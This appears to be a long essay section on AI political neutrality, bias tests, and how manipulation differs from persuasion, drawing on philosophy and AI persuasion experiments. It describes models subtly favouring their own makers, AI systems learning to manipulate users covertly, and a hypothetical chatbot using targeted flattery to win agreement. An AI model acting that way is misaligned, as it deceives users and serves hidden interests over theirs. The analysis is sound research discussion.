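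This seems right to me when a claim is plainly true or false. But it assumes that the checker makes mistakes equally often on both sides, and the total number of blocked drafts can't show whether it does. For example, two parties, A and B, might each have 1,000 drafts, with false claims in 300 of A's and 100 of B's, and the checker might catch 90% of the false drafts.

| | A's drafts blocked | Accurate A drafts blocked | B's drafts blocked | Accurate B drafts blocked |
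|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker wrongly blocks 5% of accurate drafts from both parties | 305 | 35 | 135 | 45 |
| Checker wrongly blocks 15% of A's accurate drafts and 5% of B's | 375 | 105 | 135 | 45 |

In both cases the checker blocks more than twice as many of A's drafts as B's. In the first, A has no complaint against the checker, which blocks more of B's accurate drafts than A's. In the second, A's supporters are three times as likely as B's to have an accurate draft blocked, and they would be right to call the rule biased in practice. Unequal effects are therefore a good reason to have people from both parties check a sample of blocked drafts, though they don't prove bias.

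A checker may also treat opinions as errors. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the pro-Trump model produced a paragraph praising Trump's courage in waving off his guards and raising his fist after he was attacked. The checker identified no factual mistake but gave the paragraph 80 out of 100, describing its view of his courage as "subjective and not universally agreed upon". It made a similar comment about praise for Harris's sincerity. A rule against claims that aren't universally agreed upon would prohibit almost all campaign speech. A ban on falsehood can be defended as neutral only if it is limited to claims that evidence can settle.

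### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be completely neutral. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are a political position too. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. No one can fully check whether a developer has succeeded, because its real intentions are hidden and the consequences of its actions are uncertain. Training also introduces biases, and a model's answers vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a particular person a slanted answer.

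They allow for one possible exception. If one already accepts values such as tolerance, a principle might be neutral in its justification, meaning that its defenders don't rely on the claim that one way of life is better than another. This is close to neutrality of purpose, and it may be the most that a developer can honestly promise about its rules.

Otherwise, Fisher and colleagues recommend approximating neutrality and describe eight ways to do it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give a related answer that avoids the question, present all the reasonable views, or take a side and label it as biased. Across many answers, a developer can make the model treat all users alike, make it reflect each user's views, or publish an account of its biases. Society can also rely on many models with different biases.

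These approximations conflict, because a model can't both treat all users alike and reflect each user's views. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model which refuses on only one side becomes biased overall, even if each refusal seems reasonable. This matters for rules on persuasion because refusal is the safeguard that developers reach for most easily.

Someone also has to decide which questions deserve a balanced answer. The researchers wanted direct answers when they asked models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave several viewpoints 69% of the time. One could see this as careful neutrality or as a failure to affirm basic rights, such as freedom from slavery.

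### Neutrality as equal approval

Another approach is to define neutrality by how the two sides of an issue rate an answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first excludes every answer that could be improved for one side without making it worse for the other. The remaining answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier. The paper defines the neutral answer as the one on this frontier for which the two sides' average approval differs least.

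For example, suppose the two sides' approval scores are 0.80 and 0.45 for one answer, 0.68 and 0.69 for a second, and 0.50 and 0.50 for a third. The third is perfectly balanced, but both sides prefer the second to it, so the second is the neutral one. On this definition, a flat refusal wouldn't be neutral just because it annoyed everyone equally.

The researchers took 200 questions on 20 American issues from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry, and collected answers from five companies' models. They also had OpenAI's GPT 5.4 write one-sided answers and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. Then 7,434 Americans gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, from strong disapproval (0) to strong approval (1).

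Balanced answers scored 0.68 with people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with those on the liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured, only slightly higher than balanced ones, and less than 0.50 with the other. The models' ordinary answers were less even. GPT's scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals, the largest gap of the five models, and Claude's, Gemini's and Llama's also scored higher with liberals. Grok's were nearly even, at 0.60 and 0.61, but neither side liked them much. This fits an earlier study by the Stanford economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, which found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in the models (Harrison, 2025).

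Asking people means the company doesn't have to judge its own answers. But people's approval doesn't show that an answer is accurate, and an answer could please both sides by leaving out a fact that neither wants to hear. Stray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, instead of questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. As a result, their definition is of little use for dealing with the false claims in Lin and colleagues' experiments. It also works less well where people object to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points when they got the balanced answer instead of one that agreed with them.

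### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each written in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. On a scale where 1 is very biased, the worst older model scored 0.138, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. It estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers in real use showed any political bias. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones.

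OpenAI's low numbers and the liberal lean that Stray and colleagues found in a later GPT model could both be accurate. OpenAI's estimate covers all ChatGPT use, most of which isn't political, and its grader checked for specific faults. An answer could have none of those faults and still please liberals more than conservatives.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposing requests, such as essays for and against a policy. A grader compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. With 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3% on the same test for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Part of the improvement came from requests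 to convince the user of a position, the kind of request a persuasion rule would affect.

Stray and colleagues complain that companies' tests are opaque, look only at the American left and right, and don't ask people. The first complaint seems unfair to Anthropic, which published its questions and its instructions to the grader. The other two are fairer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader in a comparison that included its own answers, although Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, and the two graders agreed on 92% of it. Anthropic explained in an appendix that they disagreed because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Most people wouldn't call it even-handed if one person asked for a persuasive essay and got a bland summary while their opponent got the essay.

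### Models and their makers' interests

A model can be even-handed between left and right and still favour the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked about each story in 25 ways and scored how favourable the answers were. They then estimated how much more favourably a company's models answered about its own bad news than about other companies'. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI all favoured their makers. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

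The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always defends its own company and always condemns the others. That is small enough for a user to miss. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to sort out a bill, and advised the user not to change anything significant about their relationship with the company. That advice might be sensible in a single case. The pattern appeared only across thousands of answers, and Finke and Casper don't know whether the companies intended it.

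For rules on persuasion, this matters most when the argument is about AI companies. Suppose a campaign for stricter regulation asks Claude to check a leaflet about Anthropic for misleading claims, or Anthropic uses Claude to enforce a ban on such claims. The rule would be neutral in its wording, and perhaps in its purpose, but if Claude were slightly biased in Anthropic's favor, it would find slightly too many faults in the leaflet. The tests of left-right balance would not detect this bias.

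### A neutral model and a neutral rule

Most of these measurements concern what a model says when it answers a question, but a rule on persuasion mainly concerns what users may ask it to write. For those requests, neutrality requires equally good help for each side rather than balance within each text. The council candidate who wants a speech against a bypass should get a one-sided speech, and her opponents should get an equally good one. Insisting on a paragraph about shorter journey times would make her speech worse without making the model fairer.

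So a model can decline to give its own opinion on the bypass and still write one-sided speeches for anyone who asks. Another model might give slanted answers to questions while following a rule that treats every campaign's requests alike.

OpenAI's test allows for this difference, since it doesn't count one-sided coverage as a fault when the user has asked for one side. Anthropic's approach is less consistent. It wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values. But since early 2024 it has also trained Claude on character traits that include not producing rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda". Taken literally, that is close to a ban on all political persuasion, which can have unequal effects. Anthropic revises these traits regularly, and its practice seems to have become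 more permissive. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists creating campaign content among the legitimate requests Claude should fulfil, and prohibits deceptive campaigns instead.

A developer could use Anthropic's paired requests to test a rule as well as a model. It could send matching requests from opposing campaigns, with its filters switched on, and publish how often it refused each side and how good the drafts were. It would need to include disputes that don't divide into left and right, such as the bypass, and disputes the developer has a stake in, such as AI regulation. The results would show whether the developer was applying its rule to both campaigns in the same way, which outsiders now mostly have to guess. Equal refusal rates wouldn't, however, make a ban on political persuasion fair to a challenger who can't afford staff.

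## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Many people who worry about persuasive AI would restrict manipulation but leave other political persuasion alone. A challenger with no paid staff could still use a model to write honest letters to every voter in town. Restricting only manipulation is the main reply to the free-speech objection, because developers would judge the method of persuasion and could ignore the viewpoint. But the reply works only if people can tell manipulation from persuasion, preferably without first deciding who is right.

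Philosophers haven't agreed on what separates manipulation from persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates the problem with Irving, who has failed to give Tonya a good enough reason to do what he wants. He could charm her, nag her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all of these manipulation. None is rational persuasion, and none is coercion, which leaves the victim only one acceptable option. A definition has to cover most of these tactics without classifying every appeal to emotion as manipulation.

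### Influence that bypasses reason

On the simplest account, manipulation changes what people do without engaging their reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. A message flashed too quickly to notice would make viewers buy a Coke without giving them anything to think about, and almost anyone would call that manipulation.

Taken literally, though, this account excludes all of Irving's tactics, since Tonya can think about what to do before she gives in. Some manipulators even need their victims to reason. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants a handkerchief so that Othello will infer that his wife is unfaithful.

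A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation, and it covers too much. A photograph of a car crash may stop people texting at the wheel without telling them anything new. Someone who asks a bully "how would you feel if he did that to you?" is appealing to feelings more than to facts. Even dressing up for a job interview would count, because one good suit is poor evidence of what a person is usually like. Defenders can rightly reply that emotional appeals are sometimes rational, but then they have to explain which ones are, and that is close to the original question of what separates manipulation from persuasion.

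### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Manipulators influence people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. Under this definition, manipulation threatens people's control over their own decisions because they can't allow for a motive they don't know about. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for AI, and found that people's beliefs moved 78% less towards a model's hidden objective when the chat interface exposed the model's tactics.

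The standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone. They know what he is doing and why, but many people would still call it manipulation. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, concludes that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, treating secrecy as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

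*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. It concludes that researchers would need to show by experiment that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

### Trickery

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, so lying is one kind of manipulation. An emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention falls short if someone dwells on a thing that hardly matters to the decision.

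This account fits Iago well, since he gives Othello a false belief and a jealousy that the facts don't justify. The photograph of the car crash doesn't count as manipulation under it, because fear is a suitable response to a real danger. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls this account the most influential and says it avoids the counterexamples that defeated several others, though he rejects it.

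Pressure is again the difficulty. If a boy believes his friends will drop him unless he smokes, and they really will, his belief is true and his anxiety fits his situation. Noggle replied in 2025 with a broader theory that manipulation induces mistakes, and that pressure does so by getting people to act against their own better judgement. That probably describes most parents who give in to nagging. But if the boy calmly decides that he values his friends more than his health, they have still pressured him even though he followed his own judgement.

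Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards apply. Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to induce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. Other philosophers say the state must actually be faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks.

### Playing on a weakness

Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or "by playing upon a supposed weakness". On his view, pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will make the target unable to resist. This covers nagging as well as trickery, and it explains why the same words can be harmless to one person and manipulative to another. It also fits a common fear about personal data. *Online Manipulation* cites a report that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". In *Technology, autonomy, and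 manipulation*, Susser and colleagues combine exploiting weakness with secrecy, defining online manipulation as covert influence that exploits people's "decision-making vulnerabilities".

Manipulators can exploit people's strengths as well as their weaknesses. A charity collector who makes a conscientious woman feel guilty for walking past is using one of her virtues, and needn't tell her anything false. If conscientiousness counts as a weakness just because the collector can exploit it, then a weakness is whatever manipulators use, and defining manipulation as exploiting weaknesses is circular.

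### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator chooses a method because it works and does not care whether it shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Klenk used to call this carelessness. He explained in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped the word because it made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

The account easily covers nagging, since the teenager doesn't care whether his tenth request gives his parents any reason that the first nine didn't. It also doesn't require manipulators to plan to mislead anyone. Someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to may not want to deceive anyone, but they aren't trying to reveal the truth either, and Klenk thinks this resembles manipulation more than deception.

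Suppose a campaign writes twenty honest leaflets, tests them all and prints the one that wins the most votes, without caring whether it contains a good reason. A volunteer writes an identical leaflet and believes every word of it. On Klenk's account, the campaign is manipulating its readers and the volunteer isn't, although both leaflets give readers the same reasons. That may be a fair criticism of the campaign's attitude, but it would be a strange reason to keep the leaflet from anyone.

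### Definitions written for AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on systems that learn to manipulate people without being designed to. It identifies four elements that a definition of manipulation might include and describes a problem with each.

- *Incentives.* A system has an incentive to change people if doing so earns it more reward in training. To find out, researchers can draw a diagram of what the system's actions affect and what earns reward. If a path from action to reward runs through the user's state of mind, the incentive exists. A video service rewarded for viewing time, for example, might gain by getting people hooked on a long series. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive.
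- *Intent.* A system has intent, in this sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates systematic manipulation from accidents, but there is no agreed way to measure it.
- *Covertness.* This is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that people who know about the influence and accept it are being persuaded, while those who know and don't accept it are being coerced. On that view, the nagged parents are victims of coercion, which seems much too strong.
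- *Harm.* To measure harm, researchers need to know how people would have turned out without the system. People's politics change anyway, so the choice of comparison can favour one side, and Carroll and colleagues warn that defining harmful changes of belief will be "politically fraught".

They also consider a definition that leaves out harm and counts all intentional influence as manipulation. This is too broad, because it would include a program that teaches mathematics, which is supposed to change what its students believe.

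*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, offers definitions that a developer could try to apply. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making.

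El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to someone's control over their own thinking, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm, as when a model gives good reasons for counting calories to someone who is already underweight. The researchers focus on process harm, partly because people agree more about it than about which outcomes are bad.

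This distinction is attractive as a reply to the free-speech objection because a developer could condemn a method without condemning the conclusion. But El-Sayed and colleagues admit that it is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach may cite sound medical research and shame a client about her body in the same conversation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into a test in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They counted manipulative tactics to measure the process, but their measure of outcomes also included people convinced by honest arguments.

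The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Open nagging fits neither definition. Full understanding is also a demanding standard, since few patients fully understand why the drug their doctor recommends will work. Bengio and colleagues call the distinction contentious, and expect that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications of AI.

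### Six hard cases

The accounts are easier to compare on the same examples:

- A health department shows a real diseased lung and gives accurate death rates to frighten people out of smoking.
- An attack advert lists four votes that a senator cast against hospital funding. It leaves out that she voted each time for a larger sum. Every statement in it is true.
- A man wants his neighbour to sign a petition. He knows she worries that the street dislikes her, so he has a model write her a letter hinting that everyone will notice who signed.
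- A preacher who believes in hell describes it so movingly that half the congregation is in tears.
- A chatbot tells a user how unusually perceptive he is, then gives him honest arguments for a carbon tax.
- An AI announces what it is and what it wants people to believe. It uses only honest, relevant arguments, and convinces 98 of every 100 people.

The table shows whether each case counts as manipulation under each account. It uses the looser version of bypassing reason, because under the strict version none of the six cases would count.

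| Case | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Plays on a weakness | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-smoking advert | Yes | No | No, if the fear fits the danger | No | Depends why the department chose the picture |
| Attack advert | No | Partly, since the aim is open but the omission isn't | Yes, if viewers infer something false | No | Probably |
| Letter to the neighbour | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
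| Sermon about hell | Yes | No | Depends whose standards apply | Unclear | No, if the preacher thinks the fear shows people a real reason |
| Flattering chatbot | Yes | Yes, if the user misses the purpose of the praise | Yes, if he doesn't deserve it | Yes | Yes |
| Irresistible honest AI | No | No | No | No | Depends how it chooses its arguments |

The accounts largely agree about the letter and the flattering chatbot, which involve influencing one particular person in private. They disagree about the two adverts and the sermon, which address the public. The reply to the free-speech objection is therefore weakest in the public cases, where that objection matters most.

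The attack advert shows why a ban on false statements wouldn't remove all trickery. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling him about recent crashes, all of them real. But every advocate selects facts, and voters expect campaigns to do so. The advert seems more misleading than an ordinary one-sided speech because it leaves out a fact that reverses the meaning of the facts it includes. A developer would have to research the senator's record to discover the omission.

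El-Sayed and colleagues rank persuasive techniques by how likely they are to cause process harm, with deception and openly manipulative strategies such as threats at the top, flattery and selective use of facts in the middle, and personalisation at the bottom. Personalising an honest argument can be considerate, as when someone urges a friend with a history of burnout to take a break. The letter to the neighbour would score badly more for its social pressure than for being personal. The anti-smoking advert is harder to place. El-Sayed and colleagues define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, which the advert doesn't do, but they also list stirring up negative emotions in general as a manipulative strategy.

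### An honest argument that almost nobody can resist

The AI that convinces 98 people in 100 is imaginary, but it resembles something people really fear. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses "hypersuasion", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for influence that is irresistible and cheap to use on large numbers of people. People tend to imagine that such influence works by trickery. If we suppose that it doesn't, we can ask whether anything about it is still objectionable.

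By almost every definition, this AI isn't manipulative, since it hides nothing and gives its listeners reasons they can state and defend. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion as influence that people can at least theoretically resist, and coercion as influence through irresistible incentives such as a threat of violence. The AI threatens nobody, so if its arguments were strictly irresistible, it would fit neither definition.

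Being unable to resist an argument isn't always bad. Hardly anyone who follows the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers can go on doubting it, and nobody feels wronged. But nobody can prove the opposite just as convincingly. Suppose, by contrast, that the AI can persuade 98% of people that a new tax will raise more than it costs to collect, and 98% of other people that it won't. If the AI argues each side to 500 people, it will convince 490 in each group, and the 490 in one of the groups will be wrong. The AI needn't have said anything false, because someone can select facts to support opposite conclusions, as the attack advert shows.

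Swapping sides in this way reveals a dangerous power without anyone having to know the truth about the tax. It doesn't test for manipulation, since barristers also argue either side for a living, though with far less success. A stricter version would make the AI present the strongest objections to its own case. If it could still convince nearly everyone of either conclusion, its reasons alone could hardly explain its success. Observers would have to suspect that it was exploiting some weakness in its listeners, even if they couldn't identify it.

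An AI that could do this only for true conclusions would be less worrying, but its owner would still choose the subjects. The owner could convince the whole country of every embarrassing fact about one party and never mention the other party's. This is a problem of power, and a ban on manipulation wouldn't address it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example on a smaller scale, in which someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has asked them to stop is going too far but doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone. Scanlon's 1972 theory would protect the AI's arguments, since they work only by convincing people. Anyone who feared OpenAI's old Critical level would see a serious gap in a policy that restricted only manipulation.

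### What a developer can know about intent

Several accounts depend on the manipulator's state of mind, which causes different problems for models and users. A model may have no intentions at all. Philosophers have responded by dropping the intent requirement, denying that software can manipulate, or saying that it manipulates in a looser sense. Others blame a designer who took too little care to prevent manipulation. Klenk, in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, excludes only accidental influence, so generative AI could still count as manipulating people.

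A developer doesn't have to settle this to investigate its own model. It can use something like Carroll and colleagues' test to check whether the model behaves as if it were planning to influence people. It could run the flattering chatbot with thousands of simulated users, some who like praise and some who find it irritating. If the chatbot replaces praise with sympathy for the second group, and always offers either one just before the same argument, that is good evidence that the compliments are there to win agreement. The developer also knows what it rewarded in training. Klenk's account may be too broad here, because a model trained only to win approval learns whatever works, and so would count as manipulative almost by design.

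A developer often can't see a user's intentions, just as it can't recognise a phishing email from the request alone. If the man with the petition asks only for a friendly letter that mentions how close everyone on the street is, the request looks innocent. The developer can't see the audience either, so it doesn't know whether the words will reach someone they could hurt.

A rule against manipulation is much easier to apply to a model's own conversations than to text that users take away. In a conversation, the developer can check what the model said and what the user knew. When a user asks for a draft, the developer has to guess about both the user and the eventual reader, whom it will never encounter. Users also have the strongest claim to be speaking for themselves when they ask for help with drafts.

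### Who decides what a good reason is

A developer that can't read minds could judge the message itself. Under the version of the trickery account that uses objective standards, it would ask whether the message produces a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Some campaigners against abortion show photographs of aborted foetuses, and some campaigners for refugees show photographs of drowned children. The photographs may all be genuine, but whether horror is a suitable response or a distraction from the real question depends largely on what one already thinks about abortion or borders. Staff would therefore face the same problem as in judging warnings about crime and floods.

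El-Sayed and colleagues' focus on process doesn't fully avoid this problem. Their list of manipulative strategies includes scapegoating, which they define as unfairly blaming a person or group for something that largely has other causes. A leaflet may blame high rents on landlords, immigrants or planning laws. To decide which of these is scapegoating, a developer needs a view on why rents are high, and economists and political parties disagree about that.

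Holding speakers to their own standards would avoid the political judgement, since a sincere campaigner passes whatever her cause, but it brings back the problem of intent. This test also fits AI models badly. The political theorist Keith Dowding argues that in good democratic argument, people don't appeal to reasons they reject or emotions they don't share. A model that writes speeches for and against a bypass has no position of its own on it, so only the user's convictions could matter.

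Defining manipulation as hidden influence is the most viewpoint-neutral option, because people on both sides can check whether a chatbot conceals who runs it without judging whether its cause is good. A rule based on secrecy would miss nagging and most attack adverts. That is a drawback, though probably a smaller one than having a company decide which political emotions are appropriate.

Being too ready to see manipulation is also dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can use the claim that manipulation undermines free choice to undermine the free choice of others, especially those outside the elite. A company that believed a party's voters had been manipulated would have an excuse to ignore what those voters said they wanted.

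### The comparison with fraud

Defenders of a rule against manipulation can reply that other prohibitions have unclear edges too. Courts punish fraud, although it can be hard to tell a lie from a salesman's exaggeration. They set aside wills for undue influence, which roughly means that someone abused a position of trust or power over the signer, although there is no exact point at which a devoted nephew becomes domineering. According to Carroll and colleagues, financial regulators forbid market manipulation without a consistent explanation of why some trading practices are legal and others aren't. American law requires intent for this offence, but British law doesn't.

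Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only typical features that a case can have more or less of, and therefore no clear boundary. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI, listing features that need not all be present. Sunstein also doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition would be enough for the legal right he proposes against certain forms of manipulation.

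The comparison is a good reply to anyone who says that companies must do nothing until philosophers agree. No one needs a theory of manipulation to condemn a chatbot that poses as a voter's doctor. It is a weaker defence of a general rule, because the harm done by an unclear boundary depends on how many cases fall near it. If reviewers decided every clear case correctly and did no better than a coin toss on the rest, they would get 1% of all cases wrong when 2% were unclear, and 20% wrong when 40% were unclear. A thief who pretends to be a bank is clearly committing fraud. The leading accounts of manipulation disagree about the adverts and the sermon, which were chosen as hard cases but are ordinary examples of public speech.

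The central cases of fraud also involve claims that people can check. Cheong, in *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, reports Norton's distinction between deception, which involves false claims about verifiable facts, and manipulation, which can exploit someone's emotions without any false claim. When a court has to judge a vague charge such as undue influence, it hears witnesses from both sides about a particular will, and the loser may be able to appeal. A developer's filter judges a draft in seconds, usually from the text alone and before anyone has read it.

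Even commercial law struggles with personalised influence. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that courts often ask how a reasonable person would understand an advert. That question makes little sense when a company has designed the advert for one individual at one moment. The company may also be unable to recover every version it showed, whereas an AI developer that keeps its chat logs would at least have a record of the exact words.

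Fraud is almost always wrong, but people put up with a lot of mild manipulation and sometimes value it. For Cohen, soothing someone's insecurities so that a social occasion goes smoothly counts as manipulation, and the philosopher Sarah Buss thinks that courtship may require some manipulation. A developer therefore needs a reason to restrict a particular kind of influence beyond the fact that it counts as manipulation.

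The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, never just because it is manipulation. If so, a developer could list specific wrongs, such as impersonation and threats, and drop the general term. But it is hard to show that every clearly wrongful case infringes a right that people have independent reason to believe in. The man who wrote to his anxious neighbour didn't lie about who he was or make an explicit threat, so a developer using such a list might well allow his letter.

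## What experiments on AI persuasion show about that line

The largest changes of opinion that researchers have measured so far come from conversations in which a model argues for a position and supports it with many facts. This limits how much good a ban on manipulation could do, because most accounts of manipulation would cover such a conversation only if the facts were wrong, as some of them were.

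### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested which changes to a model make it better at shifting political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 models. The researchers had told each model to argue for a position from a politically balanced set covering 707 issues. The largest model was more than 10,000 times the scale of the smallest.

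How people trained and instructed the models affected their persuasiveness more than model size or targeting did, though size and targeting are common worries. Post-training, which adapts a model to a purpose after its main training, made models up to 51% more persuasive. Instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative gains, so if an ordinary conversation moved opinion by 8 points, a 51% gain would raise that to about 12.

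The methods worked by getting models to produce more information. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, arguments packed with facts and evidence persuaded people most, but they tended to be less accurate the more information they contained. The researchers measured accuracy by checking 466,769 of the models' claims.

A rule against targeting would therefore have missed most of the gain in persuasiveness in these experiments. But the evidence on targeting is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than untailored ones. To weaken the most effective method, a developer would have to make its models less informative, and few people would call that protection from manipulation.

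### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade for sport or for a living. The four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the three on political opinion, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, talked for about 14 minutes with a model or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group talked with a model about a non-political topic.

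The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and earned more if they did well against the AI. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
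|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (a separate comparison) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive.

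The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The models then did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. Answering quickly and at length does not count as a wrong under any of the philosophers' accounts of manipulation.

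In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied more on information.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The model had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

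Donors' accounts of that conversation were less reassuring. They rated the model higher than the canvassers on "commitment escalation", which usually means winning small agreements before asking for a larger one. Many people would be more suspicious of that tactic than of facts about vaccines and school meals. But the donors rated the model higher on all seven tactics in the questionnaire, so they may just have been reporting that it convinced them.

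The methods that change opinions may also differ from those that get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report from that work that a method's effect on opinions can be unrelated to its effect on actions, and that dense information is less effective at producing action. A campaign that wants people who already agree with it to turn out might therefore choose other methods, possibly including more manipulative ones.

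### Whether more claims mean more reasons

Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, which suggests that false claims also persuaded people, though 13 groups are too few for a precise comparison.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the pattern, and it matters a great deal which is right. Suppose a model makes 37 claims in favour of a new railway. Each claim might give the listener a little more reason to support it, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point she cares about, such as the journey to her mother's house. Both would be rational persuasion, provided the claims were honest and she could examine them.

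But she might also be unable to weigh 37 claims in 15 minutes, and take their number as a sign that the case must be strong. The model would then be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition if it is likely to damage her decision-making. The same transcript could therefore be legitimate argument or manipulation depending on how the listener processed it, and no one, including the developer, can tell that from the text.

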